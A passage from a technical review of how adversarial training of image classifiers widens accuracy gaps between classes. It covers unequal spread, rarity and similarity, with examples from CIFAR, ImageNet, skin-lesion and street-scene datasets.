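| Amerehi and Healy, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20.9% → 32.2% | 15.7 → 17.8 | 24.1 |

Proportional growth accounts for most of the widening. The observed spread exceeds this benchmark by 0.2 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, is close to or below it on CIFAR-100, and is well below it on ImageNet. The benchmark is too high where some classes start with a large error, because no class's error can exceed 100%. This probably explains part of the shortfall on ImageNet.

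An equal loss in every class is also a reasonable benchmark, alongside proportional growth. If every class had lost the same number of points, the standard deviation would not have changed, so by this benchmark adversarial training made classes more unequal in all eight experiments. The objection is correct that much of the widening accompanies the overall rise in errors, but this does not make it harmless, because the extra errors still fall mainly on the classes that already had the most.

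Average accuracy also does not determine the weakest class's accuracy. Ahn's PGD and TRADES models had similar average clean accuracy, 49.6% and 47.7%, but their worst-class accuracy was 1% and 11%. The standard deviations were 21.6 and 17.3 points. In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10, TRADES also had a lower average but higher worst-class accuracy. With MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10, however, it was lower on both measures. Xu and colleagues answer the objection with a simplified mathematical model in which the hard class loses accuracy although the average barely changes.

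Other causes of lower accuracy also affect classes unequally, but the worst-affected class can differ. Benz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model on images with fog, frost, blur and other natural corruptions. Accuracy was lowest on cats under adversarial attack, but lowest on dogs under most of the corruptions. With Gaussian noise, accuracy on frogs was unusually high because the model labelled many other images as frogs.

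Data augmentation is a closer comparison. Developers add altered copies of their training images, such as random crops, so that the model learns to cope with variation. Adversarial training is a form of augmentation in which an attack chooses the alteration. Amerehi and Healy cite *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that random cropping can raise average accuracy while greatly reducing it in certain classes. Such losses are therefore not peculiar to adversarial training, and a team has reason to recheck each class after any substantial change to how it trains a model.

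### Robust accuracy and the size of the budget

In a literal sense, adversarial training creates the disparity in robust accuracy at 8/255, since the standard model scores zero on every class. Under a weaker attack, however, standard models also have unequal accuracy across classes. Zhao and colleagues also used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the image in a single step. Under FGSM, the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a mean robust accuracy of 18.6% and a worst-class accuracy of 9.0%, compared with 56.7% and 26.7% for the adversarially trained model.

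The standard deviation across classes doubled, from about 8 points to 16, but the NSD, which divides it by the mean, fell from 0.436 to 0.283. Amerehi and Healy's ImageNet results under a 40-step PGD attack show the same pattern. The standard deviation rose from 4.7 to 15.8 points, but as a share of mean robust accuracy it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Relative to mean accuracy, the standard models were therefore more unequal across classes.

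A developer who wants a stronger security claim may train with a larger perturbation budget. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) tested how this affects individual classes by training CIFAR-10 models with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and subjecting them all to the same attacks. For a ResNet-18 under an FGSM attack at 16/255, mean robust accuracy rose from 29.0% to 42.9% as the training budget grew. The standard deviation across classes also rose, from 13.8 to 18.8 points (a variance of 0.019 to 0.035). Ma and colleagues concluded that there is a tradeoff between average robustness and equality between classes.

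Variance alone is weak evidence for that, because the mean rose as well. The standard deviation divided by the mean fell slightly for the ResNet-18, from 0.47 to 0.44, but rose for a ResNet-50, from 0.39 to 0.48. The robust accuracies of individual classes, for the ResNet-50 under the same attack, are stronger evidence.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Mean of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
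| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Mean robust accuracy improved by 12 points, while cats and deer each lost about 4 points, a decline in both absolute and relative terms. A team that raised the budget to strengthen an aggregate security claim would have made the cat and deer classes easier to attack.

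Ma and colleagues measured only robust accuracy. Ahn also measured clean accuracy, training at seven perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. With both PGD and TRADES, average clean accuracy fell steadily and its spread across classes widened as the budget grew. Robust accuracy, measured with an attack at 8/255, hardly improved once the training budget passed 8/255, and with TRADES it declined.

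Adversarial training affected two CIFAR-100 classes, chairs and foxes, very differently. The adversarially trained models recognised unaltered chairs about as well as the standard model did, even at a budget of 16/255. Clean accuracy on foxes fell below 20% with PGD training as the budget grew, and robust accuracy stayed under 5% at every budget, so the large loss of clean accuracy came with almost no protection against attack.

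## Why some classes lose more than others

Researchers have offered three explanations for the unequal losses: some classes are more spread out than others, some are rarer in the training data, and some look more like their neighbours. All three start from the fact that an attacker can push every input some distance towards the boundary between classes. Adversarial training therefore places the boundary as if the classes were closer together than they are. Which class this hurts depends on how the classes differ, and the three explanations can predict losses for different classes on the same data.

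### Unequal spread

Xu and colleagues analysed two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), one wider than the other. For example, if each input is a single number, the hard class could have a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Training sets a threshold, and the classifier assigns every input above it to the hard class.

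Standard training is designed to find the threshold with the lowest average error. The two curves are equally high at that point, because otherwise shifting the threshold slightly in one direction would remove more errors in one class than it added in the other. In this case the curves meet at about −0.34, slightly on the easy class's side of the midpoint.

An attacker with a budget of 1 moves hard inputs down by 1 and easy inputs up by 1, so adversarial training in effect works with means of +1 for the hard class and −1 for the easy class. At the old threshold, the shifted easy curve is twice as high as the shifted hard curve. Moving the threshold to the right therefore corrects, at first, about two easy inputs for every hard input it misclassifies. Total errors keep falling until the threshold reaches about 0.24, where the curves are level again.

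| | Standard (threshold −0.34) | Adversarial (threshold 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, hard class | 87.9% | 81.1% |
| Clean accuracy, easy class | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Clean accuracy, overall | 91.5% | 89.9% |
| Robust accuracy, hard class | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Robust accuracy, easy class | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Robust accuracy, overall | 74.7% | 77.0% |

Overall clean accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, while the hard class loses 6.8 and the easy class gains 3.5. The drop in average accuracy therefore does not by itself explain the wider gap. The hard class also becomes easier to attack, as its robust accuracy falls by 10 points while overall robust accuracy rises.

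The general result has the same form. Let a be the distance from each mean to the midpoint, σ the easy class's standard deviation and K > 1 the ratio of the two standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The clean errors are then

standard training: easy Φ(A − K√(A² + q)), hard Φ(−KA + √(A² + q))

adversarial training: easy Φ(B − K√(B² + q) − ε/σ), hard Φ(−KB + √(B² + q) − ε/(Kσ))

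where A = 2a/((K² − 1)σ), B = 2(a − ε)/((K² − 1)σ) and q = 2 ln K/(K² − 1). In the worked example, A is 1.33, B is 0.67 and q is 0.46. Xu and colleagues proved that adversarial training always raises the hard class's clean error in this setting and always lowers the easy class's, provided the budget is too small to carry one mean across to the other side. Their theorems allow any number of features, but with d equally informative features the problem reduces to the one-dimensional case, with both the distance and the budget multiplied by √d.

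The prediction that the easy class gains clean accuracy is wrong for real networks, since every class lost clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 measurements. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and add many weak features to the model, each of which separates the classes by less than the attacker's budget. A standard classifier benefits from these features, but an attacker can reverse them, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and both classes lose accuracy. In the extended theorem, the hard class loses more.

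If we add 48 weak features with means of ±0.5 to the worked example, the standard classifier gets 99.5% of the hard class and 99.8% of the easy class right. Adversarial training discards the weak features and returns to the threshold of 0.24, which gets 81.1% of the hard class and 98.7% of the easy class right. Accuracy falls by about 18 points on the hard class and 1 point on the easy class.

Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers on simulated two-dimensional points from two classes, with variances of 2 and 1, using a perturbation budget of 0.5. Adversarial training moved the boundary towards the more spread-out class. This happened with both logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, and a small neural network, whose boundary can curve.

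### Unequal frequency

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but most real-world datasets do not. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied two classes with the same spread and shape, one of which is R times as frequent as the other. They split the effect of robustness on clean accuracy into a change in the direction of the classifier's weight vector and a reduction in its norm, or length.

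Their example has 4 strong features, with means of +1 for the rare class and −1 for the common class, and 48 weak features, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean but not a strong one's. The common class is e² (about 7.4) times as frequent as the rare one.

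**The change of direction.** A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The relative sizes of the weights determine their direction. Standard training uses all 52 features, which together put each class mean √(4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5²) = 4 standard deviations from the midpoint. The robust classifier gives the weak features a weight of zero, which reduces the distance to √4 = 2 and lowers accuracy on both classes. If the classes were equally common, the clean error of each would rise from 0.003% to 2.3%.

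When one class is rarer, a classifier that minimises average error should choose it only if the evidence for it, measured in log odds, exceeds ln R = 2, which accounts for the difference in frequency. In the standard classifier, the class means are 8 standard deviations apart, and each standard deviation towards the rare class adds 8 units of evidence. The boundary therefore sits 0.25 standard deviations from the midpoint, on the rare class's side. Under attack, the means are only 1 standard deviation apart, so each standard deviation adds only 1 unit of evidence, and the boundary sits 2 standard deviations from the midpoint on the same side. Before rescaling, the norm of the weight vector equals the distance between the means in each case, so it shrinks from 8 to 1.

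With D for the distance from a class mean to the midpoint and s for the norm, the clean errors are

rare class: Φ(ln R / s − D), common class: Φ(−ln R / s − D)

For the rare class, the error under standard training is Φ(0.25 − 4), or 0.009%. Adversarial training raises it to Φ(2 − 2), or 50%, because the boundary runs through the middle of the class. The change of direction alone would raise the error to only 4.0%, and the shrinkage alone to only 2.3%.

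The rare class makes up 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%, of the inputs, so a 50% error rate in that class lowers overall clean accuracy by about 6 points, to 94%. The same formulas, with the attack included, give the robust accuracies.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, rare class | 99.99% | 50.0% |
| Clean accuracy, common class | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Clean accuracy, overall | over 99.99% | 94.0% |
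| Robust accuracy, rare class | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Robust accuracy, common class | 15.9% | 99.4% |
| Robust accuracy, overall | 14.8% | 88.3% |

A security team would see overall robust accuracy rise from 15% to 88%, but the rare class's robust accuracy does not improve and its clean accuracy falls by half. A classifier that always predicted the common class would score 88.1% on both overall clean and overall robust accuracy, so the hardened model is hardly better under attack than such a classifier.

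Hu and colleagues proved that the norm of the weights always shrinks for Gaussian classes of equal shape, whichever norm defines the attacker's budget. If one class is rarer, adversarial robustness therefore always widens the gap in clean accuracy. The extra gap grows with R until the rare class's error reaches 50%, as it does in the example. They attribute the shrinkage to the fact that the equation for the robust weights is the same as for a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The attacker's budget acts as the penalty, so a bigger budget shrinks the weights more.

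The loss from the change of direction occurs in fewer cases. If the features are independent with equal spread and the perturbation budget uses the ℓ2 norm, the robust and standard classifiers point in the same direction, and equally common classes lose no accuracy.

### Heavy-tailed data

The norm result depends on the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off so slowly that extreme values are fairly common. They found two outcomes, depending on how far apart the classes are.

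With Cauchy data, an input far from both classes is almost as plausible under either one, so the evidence for the rare class is limited. If the imbalance is large compared with the distance between the classes, the standard classifier assigns every input to the common class, and the rare class has 0% accuracy both before and after adversarial training. This doesn't happen with Gaussian data, where an input far enough on the rare class's side always provides enough evidence to overcome the imbalance.

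Adversarial robustness narrows the accuracy gap between heavy-tailed classes that are far apart. For example, suppose two Cauchy classes are centred on +5 and −5 with a scale of 1, the second is twice as frequent, and the perturbation budget is 2. Robustness moves the boundary from 0.89 to 0.57, away from the rarer class, and shrinks the gap in clean accuracy from 2.3 to 1.4 points. This happens because the perturbations effectively bring the classes closer together, which makes the evidence for one class over the other build up faster near the midpoint, at least at these distances. With Gaussian classes, bringing them closer together makes the evidence build up more slowly.

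### Imbalance in real images

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of classes, removing images from one class to make it rarer. In their most demanding test, they used a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and merged ten kinds of car into one class and ten kinds of edible fruit into the other. The table gives clean accuracies at the budget with the greatest effect.

| Common : rare | Rare class, standard | Rare class, adversarial | Common class, standard | Common class, adversarial |
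|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 99% | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| 2 : 1 | 98% | 89% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 : 1 | 97% | 66% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 : 1 | 95% | 49% | 100% | 99% |

The results largely match the linear theory. When the classes are equally common, both lose 5 or 6 points, as expected from a change of direction. As the imbalance grows, the common class's loss shrinks to almost nothing, while the rare class's loss grows. On a test set with the same ten-to-one ratio, the last row would give an overall accuracy of about 94%, the same as in the worked example. Smaller perturbation budgets did less damage, but at ten to one the rare class's accuracy still fell to 64% or 79%, depending on the budget.

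The gap also widened with imbalance for linear classifiers trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST, but not for a small two-layer network trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. At an imbalance of ten to one, the network's accuracy on the rare class was already 0% after standard training, so adversarial training could not lower it further.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails in CIFAR-10. As evidence, they rescaled each dataset to have equal variance in all directions and measured the share of images further from the mean than √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The share was 52% in CIFAR-10 and 13% to 16% in MNIST. But Gaussian data would give about 50%, and heavy tails tend to lower the share because a few very distant images account for much of the average squared distance. By this measure, CIFAR-10 looks closer to Gaussian than MNIST does.

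Overlap between the classes explains most of the collapse in the rare class's accuracy. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the standard network's accuracy was only 71% and 74% on the two classes. For that amount of overlap, the Gaussian formula, without heavy tails, predicts about 9% accuracy on the rare class at a ten-to-one class ratio. Using a larger network, VGG-11, raised the measured accuracy on the rare class from 0% to 23%.

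### Similarity between classes

A third explanation, unlike the previous two, concerns what the classes depict. Benz and colleagues conjectured that a class has low accuracy because another class shares its features. In their confusion matrix for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs have the lowest accuracy and are the pair most often confused. On CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 families, most mistakes are between classes in the same family. For example, the network often confused members of the "people" family with one another but almost never with reptiles.

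They describe similarity as at least a partial cause. They also tested whether the type of feature matters by training networks on two datasets, one with mainly features an attacker can reverse and one with mainly features an attacker cannot. Accuracy differed between classes on both. Losing the features an attacker can reverse may therefore explain why accuracy falls in general, but it does not by itself explain which classes have the lowest accuracy.

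In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) explained these differences mainly by the similarity between classes, and based a training method on that explanation. They trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on cats and four kinds of non-animal. Under attack, cats had the lowest accuracy of any class in the first group and the highest in the second. The cat images were the same in both groups, so how hard cats are to classify must depend partly on the other classes.

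The experiment does not rule out unequal spread, because swapping the other four classes also changed each remaining class's spread relative to the others. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the two explanations across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using models trained with TRADES. They found a clear correlation between a class's robust accuracy and its average distance from the other classes, but no apparent correlation with its variance. This is the best evidence that similarity explains the losses better than spread does, though ten classes are few. They measured these distances inside the trained model, and a network that has failed to separate cats from dogs will place them close together, so a short distance may partly be a result of the failure.

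In a third experiment, classifiers learned to tell birds from one other class. Accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between the two classes narrowed as the other class became more distant from birds, going from deer to horses to trucks. This held for both standard and adversarial training.

Their theorems depart less from Xu and colleagues than their experiments do. They again assume two Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other, and add a parameter for the distance between them. In the first worked example, moving the easy class from −2 to −4 reduces the gap in robust accuracy after adversarial training from 24 points to 7. With only two classes, though, similarity just magnifies the effect of some other difference between them. If they had equal spread and equal frequency, there would be no gap at any distance, because each class is exactly as close to the other.

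With three classes, an attack can widen the accuracy gap between classes. Suppose three equally common classes have means of −4, 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring means, at −2 and 1.5. Clean accuracy is 97.7% for the left class, 91.0% for the middle class, where errors can occur on both sides, and 93.3% for the right class. An attack that can shift each input by up to 1 reduces these accuracies to 84.1%, 53.3% and 69.1%, respectively. The gap between the left and middle classes therefore grows from about 7 percentage points to 31.

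In this example, the attack affects both sides of each boundary equally, so adversarial training does not move the boundaries or change clean accuracy. Similarity alone therefore explains unequal robustness more readily than unequal losses of clean accuracy. It produces unequal clean losses only in combination with another mechanism, such as the loss of weak features. If two similar classes differ mainly in fine detail that an attacker can reverse, a robust classifier that ignores the detail will confuse them on unaltered images too.

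### Where the explanations name different victims

If the cause is unequal spread, the most varied class is at risk. If it is unequal frequency, the rarest class is, and if it is similarity between classes, the class that most resembles others is. These may or may not be the same class. For example, stop signs look much the same everywhere, so their class varies little, but it may be rare in the training data.

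Hu and colleagues note that a fuller theory would let classes differ in both shape and frequency. The one-dimensional example is simple enough to vary both directly. The table uses the same means, standard deviations and budget as the first worked example, but makes the spread-out class more common.

| Spread-out : compact | Spread-out class, clean accuracy | Compact class, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
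| 1 : 1 | 87.9% → 81.1% | 95.2% → 98.7% |
| 2 : 1 | 90.9% → 87.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |
| 4 : 1 | 93.6% → 100% | 83.2% → 0% |

When one class is twice as common as the other, standard training gives both the same accuracy, and adversarial training lowers the accuracy of the more common class. A team that checked only rare classes would miss this loss. When the ratio is four to one, the best robust threshold assigns every input to the common class, and the compact class's accuracy falls from 83.2% to zero. The change from one outcome to the other happens at a ratio of a little over three. Near that point, a modest change in the class ratio of the training data could determine which class the adversarially trained model fails on.

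Confusion matrices can help distinguish the mechanisms. Unequal spread and unequal frequency both cause more errors in one direction than the other. In the first worked example, the hardened classifier assigns 18.9% of hard inputs to the easy class but only 1.3% of easy inputs to the hard class. Similarity alone causes errors in both directions at similar rates. Benz and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 matrix was highly symmetric, which suggests similarity. But they do not say that the matrix came from an adversarially trained network, and such a network's matrix may be less symmetric.

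Some data from Hu and colleagues suggest that unequal spread can make one class lose more accuracy than another. In their two-class experiment with equal numbers of cats and dogs, cats lost more clean accuracy than dogs in five of the six adversarial settings. In the most extreme setting, accuracy on cats fell from 71% to 19%, while accuracy on dogs rose from 74% to 85%. The results varied a good deal between runs, but the two classes were equally common and equally close to each other, so neither frequency nor similarity can explain the pattern. If the classes differed in spread, we would expect one to lose accuracy while the other gained. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to cats being harder to learn, but they did not measure the classes' spread.

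In Ahn's experiments on CIFAR-100, chairs kept their clean accuracy under adversarial training even though they vary greatly in shape, while foxes, which resemble many other mammals, lost most of theirs. Two classes are weak evidence, but this contrast fits the explanation based on similarity between classes better than the one based on variation within a class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images in every class, so researchers can use them to test the frequency explanation only if they first remove some images, as Hu and colleagues did.

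### What the theory leaves out

The theorems describe linear classifiers. When the classes have equal shape, this restriction does not reduce accuracy, because a linear boundary is the best possible with or without an attacker. When their spreads differ, the best boundary is curved. In the one-dimensional example, it would have a second threshold at about −6.3, below which inputs are again more likely to belong to the wide class. Hardly any inputs fall there, but for images with thousands of dimensions, the difference between a linear and a curved boundary may be large. A deep network can represent a curved boundary, so the size of the loss in the linear examples cannot be used to predict its size in a network.

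They also mostly cover two classes. Hu and colleagues explain that with more classes, the boundaries divide the space into many-sided cells, and there is generally no exact formula for the share of a bell curve inside such a cell. The three-class example above avoids this difficulty only because its classes lie on a line. The evidence on the effect of similarity among ten classes is therefore experimental.

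Of the theory's assumptions, unlimited data is the most likely to make it too optimistic about rare classes. The formulas assume that training finds the best classifier for the true distribution, so in the theory a rare class suffers only because its errors count for little in the average. In practice, the model also has few examples of that class to learn from. When Hu and colleagues cut their MNIST training set to 53 images of the common digit and 5 of the rare one, standard accuracy on the rare digit fell from 97% to 88%, although the ratio was still about ten to one. Both effects may also contribute to the ImageNet losses, because at ten to one the rare class had about 1,000 training images and the common class had 10,000.

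Part of the published theory is in dispute. Ma and colleagues supported their claim of a tradeoff between robustness and fairness with a proof as well as the experiments on perturbation budgets. Hu and colleagues report that the proof of one theorem in that paper has a missing step and a false inequality. Their objection does not affect the measured losses for cats and deer, but an argument that such losses are mathematically unavoidable should not rely on that theorem.

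## Hard classes, rare classes and safety-critical classes

Unequal spread, rarity and similarity may explain why a class loses accuracy, but they don't determine how much harm its errors cause. Research on robust fairness often conflates hard, rare and safety-critical classes. The hardest class is the one a given model gets wrong most often, and the rarest is the one with the fewest training examples. A class is safety-critical if misclassifying it can contribute to a serious hazard, and only this property depends on how people use the system.

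A team has to identify the hardest, rarest and safety-critical classes in different ways. It finds the hardest class by testing the model, and the answer can change if the set of classes changes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, cats had the lowest robust accuracy when the other classes were animals and the highest when they were vehicles and other non-animals. The team finds the rarest class by counting training images. To find the safety-critical class, it has to analyze the whole system, because no test of the classifier can reveal it. The same traffic-sign classifier might control a car's brakes or help a road authority compile an inventory that a clerk later checks. A missed stop sign is dangerous only in the car, even though the classifier's accuracy on stop signs is the same in both uses.

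### When the three properties coincide

The hard classes, the rare classes and the safety-critical classes differ in *MelanomaNet* (2025), a skin-lesion classifier with standard training. *MelanomaNet* reports an overall accuracy of 85.6% on 3,800 test images from ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up skin photographs in eight categories. The table covers six of these categories.

| Class | Nature of the lesion | Test images | Class-wise accuracy |
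|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | Ordinary mole | 1,931 | 90.1% |
| Melanoma | Cancer that often spreads if untreated | 679 | 74.5% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Cancer that seldom spreads | 499 | 93.2% |
| Benign keratosis | Harmless growth | 393 | 82.7% |
| Actinic keratosis | Sun damage that can turn into cancer | 130 | 63.8% |
| Dermatofibroma | Harmless nodule | 36 | 86.1% |

Melanoma, the most dangerous class, is the second most common in the table and the second hardest. A team would therefore miss it by protecting either the rarest class, dermatofibroma, which is a harmless nodule, or the hardest of these six, actinic keratosis. The dermatofibroma accuracy is uncertain because it rests on five mistakes in 36 images, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 94%. Even so, it shows that a model doesn't necessarily do worst on a class with under 1% of the data.

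If the comparison includes only melanomas and moles, melanoma is the rarer, harder and safety-critical class.

Pedestrians are always a safety-critical class, but whether they are also a hard or rare one depends on the conditions. They are common in most driving data and usually easy to see in daylight. At night, a person in dark clothes is much harder to see, and the training data may contain few such images.

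Stop signs vary little, so they are probably easy to classify. But a classifier can still fail a safety requirement on an easy class after adversarial training. In CIFAR-10, accuracy on trucks fell less than average, yet the error rate for trucks more than doubled. This result isn't evidence about road signs, but it is a reason to test a safety-critical class even if accuracy on it has never been low.

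### Long-tailed training data

A long-tailed dataset has a few classes with many examples (the head) and many classes with few (the tail). *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) studied adversarial training on such data. It used a version of CIFAR-10 with images removed so that the most common class had 5,000 training images and the rarest had 100. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

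| Training method | Clean, all classes | Clean, rarest class | 20-step PGD, all classes | 20-step PGD, rarest class | AutoAttack, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 52.7% | 12.7% | 29.3% | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| AWP | 51.7% | 5.3% | 32.4% | 0.2% | 30.4% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 70.4% | 35.3% | 33.1% | 28.8% |
| AT-BSL | 68.4% | 63.2% | 35.9% | 22.0% | 32.3% |
| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 73.8% | 38.9% | 36.9% | 34.3% |

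AWP, a general method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, makes no adjustment for rare classes, but RoBal and AT-BSL do. During training, they add a term to each class's output that grows with the logarithm of the number of images in that class, so the network itself must produce a higher score for a rare class to reach the same loss.

Rarity can make an easy class one of the least reliable. The rarest class here is the last in the dataset, which is trucks in CIFAR-10's usual order. With balanced data, trucks are among the easiest classes, and Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 90.5% of unaltered trucks correctly. In the imbalanced experiment, which had only 100 training images of trucks, the figure was 12.7%. The two experiments used slightly different networks, but that cannot account for such a large difference.

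A team choosing by overall accuracy under AutoAttack would pick AWP over RoBal because it scores 1.6 points higher. But AWP correctly classifies 5% of unaltered trucks, compared with 70% for RoBal.

Cho and colleagues propose the method in the last row. They first train a "teacher" network on a balanced set, made by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment this gives 2,500 images per class, so each truck image appears about 25 times. They then train the final network on the full data with the same adjustment for class frequency as AT-BSL. An extra term pulls the final network's output on each attacked image towards the teacher's output on the unaltered one.

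The teachers' results show that overall and rare-class accuracy can conflict. On a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of ten to one, PGD adversarial training on all the data gave 42.7% clean accuracy overall and 20.4% on the ten rarest classes. The teacher, trained the same way on the balanced set, reached 35.7% overall but 34.6% on the rarest classes. Its robust accuracy was also lower overall (14.9% against 17.3%) but higher on the rarest classes (14.1% against 7.7%). The final network did better than both on all four measures.

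These comparisons include no network with standard training, so they do not show how much of the rare class's accuracy loss comes from adversarial training and how much from having few images. Hu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment is better evidence on this question because it measured accuracy on the rare class after both standard and adversarial training.

Cho and colleagues compared adversarial and standard training in a separate test on long-tailed CIFAR-10, using a weak attack of 2/255. Adversarial training made the network more robust overall but less robust on the rarest class, as their theorem for two Gaussian classes predicts. In practice, this reversal may occur only under weak attacks. At 8/255, standard CIFAR-10 networks typically fail on every image, so adversarial training can hardly reduce robustness on any class.

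### How much of the gap comes from rarity

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, propose RobustLT, which can be added to other adversarial training methods. It trains rare classes against a larger perturbation budget and common classes against a smaller one. Attacking a class harder in training pushes the decision boundary away from it, which offsets the effect of the more common classes on the boundary. The budget for a class grows with the square root of the logarithm of how much rarer it is than the most common class, and the average over all training images stays at 8/255. With their settings for a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest, the budgets range from 5.6/255 for the most common class to about 12.9/255 for the rarest. All budgets start at zero and grow during the first part of training.

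They report accuracy over all ten classes and over the eight rarest, so we can calculate the accuracy on the two most common. The robust accuracy figures are for a 20-step PGD attack on a wide network.

| Ratio and training method | Clean, two most common | Clean, other eight | Robust, two most common | Robust, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1, PGD adversarial training | 96.0% | 68.9% | 77.6% | 24.5% |
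| 10 : 1, with RobustLT | 96.2% | 73.5% | 73.2% | 28.1% |
| 100 : 1, PGD adversarial training | 93.3% | 40.5% | 82.4% | 10.9% |
| 100 : 1, with RobustLT | 97.3% | 42.1% | 81.2% | 13.7% |

Rarity and difficulty overlap in this comparison. If the classes keep their usual order, the two most common are airplanes and cars, which are easy even in balanced data, while the other eight include harder classes such as cats, deer, dogs and birds. Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough correction for difficulty. Their adversarially trained network saw equal numbers of every class, and it was still more accurate on airplanes and cars than on the other eight classes, by 9 points on clean images and 20 points under attack. After PGD adversarial training on imbalanced data, the gaps are 27 points on clean images and 53 points under attack when the imbalance is ten to one, and 53 and 72 points when it is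 a hundred to one. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from rarity, but a substantial part of the gap under attack would exist without it.

RobustLT narrows both gaps at ten to one and the robust gap at a hundred to one. The clean gap at a hundred to one widens slightly, from 53 to 55 points, because the two most common classes gain more than the other eight. Added to AT-BSL at a hundred to one, RobustLT raised robust accuracy on the eight rarer classes from 26.4% to 32.3%, while their clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9%. This 1.7-point drop is larger than the standard deviation of either figure across the three random datasets (0.8 and 1.0 points), but three datasets are too few to rule out chance. The safety claim depends on clean accuracy, which RobustLT did not improve in this case.

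A method designed for hard classes can also help rare ones. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, PGD adversarial training gave 13.3% robust accuracy on the 80 rarest classes. Adding DAFA, Lee and colleagues' method based on similarity between classes, raised this to 15.2%, and adding RobustLT raised it to 16.3%.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also point out that attackers can deliberately choose rare classes. A type of sign that accounts for one in a thousand signs on the road could account for most of those that attackers tamper with. Weighting robust accuracy by how often each class normally occurs would then understate the risk.

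### Driving

Papers on robust fairness often cite pedestrians to explain why the disparity matters, but measure it on unrelated classes such as cats. For example, Benz and colleagues warn about attacks on the class "human", but report results on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. The accuracy lost on cats in these experiments cannot be used to estimate how many pedestrians an adversarially trained detector would miss. That estimate requires tests on driving data.

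Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested networks that label every pixel of an image with a class, such as road, car or person. They used the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly, so roads and buildings dominate it. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated for each class by dividing the number of pixels correctly assigned to it by the number that belong to it, were assigned to it, or both. Mean IoU averages these scores, giving every class equal weight however few pixels it fills.

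Training a network called PSPNet only on attacked images reduced its clean pixel accuracy from 93.1% to 83.8% and cut its mean IoU by about half, from 66.3% to 32.7%. A second network, DeepLabv3, gave similar results. Training on half attacked and half unaltered images preserved most of the clean performance, with a pixel accuracy of 92.5% and a mean IoU of 61.9%. But it gave no real protection, since a combination of ten attacks reduced pixel accuracy to 0.03%.

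The much larger fall in mean IoU suggests that classes with few pixels, which in street scenes include people, accounted for much of the loss. But Halmosi and colleagues give no separate figure for people, so the size of the loss for that class is unknown.

Their results on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, support the same interpretation. Training PSPNet only on attacked images reduced its clean pixel accuracy from 91.9% to 79.3%, but accuracy on object pixels fell from 87.6% to 40.6%. The overall figure understates the loss on objects because about 74% of the pixels are background, which is usually the least important class.

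The effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends heavily on the network and its starting weights. Halmosi and colleagues also tested newer networks that another group had trained only on attacked images, starting from already robust weights. On unaltered images, the smaller of these had 86.4% accuracy on object pixels, compared with 88.2% for a standard version, so a large loss is avoidable, at least on this dataset.

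Object detectors draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Researchers usually rate them by average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most objects of a class with few false alarms. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) trained a detector normally and with six adversarial methods, each at a budget of 8/255, and tested it on 4,952 PASCAL VOC images. Mean AP over 20 classes on unaltered images was 0.752 with standard training and between 0.43 and 0.52 with the adversarial methods.

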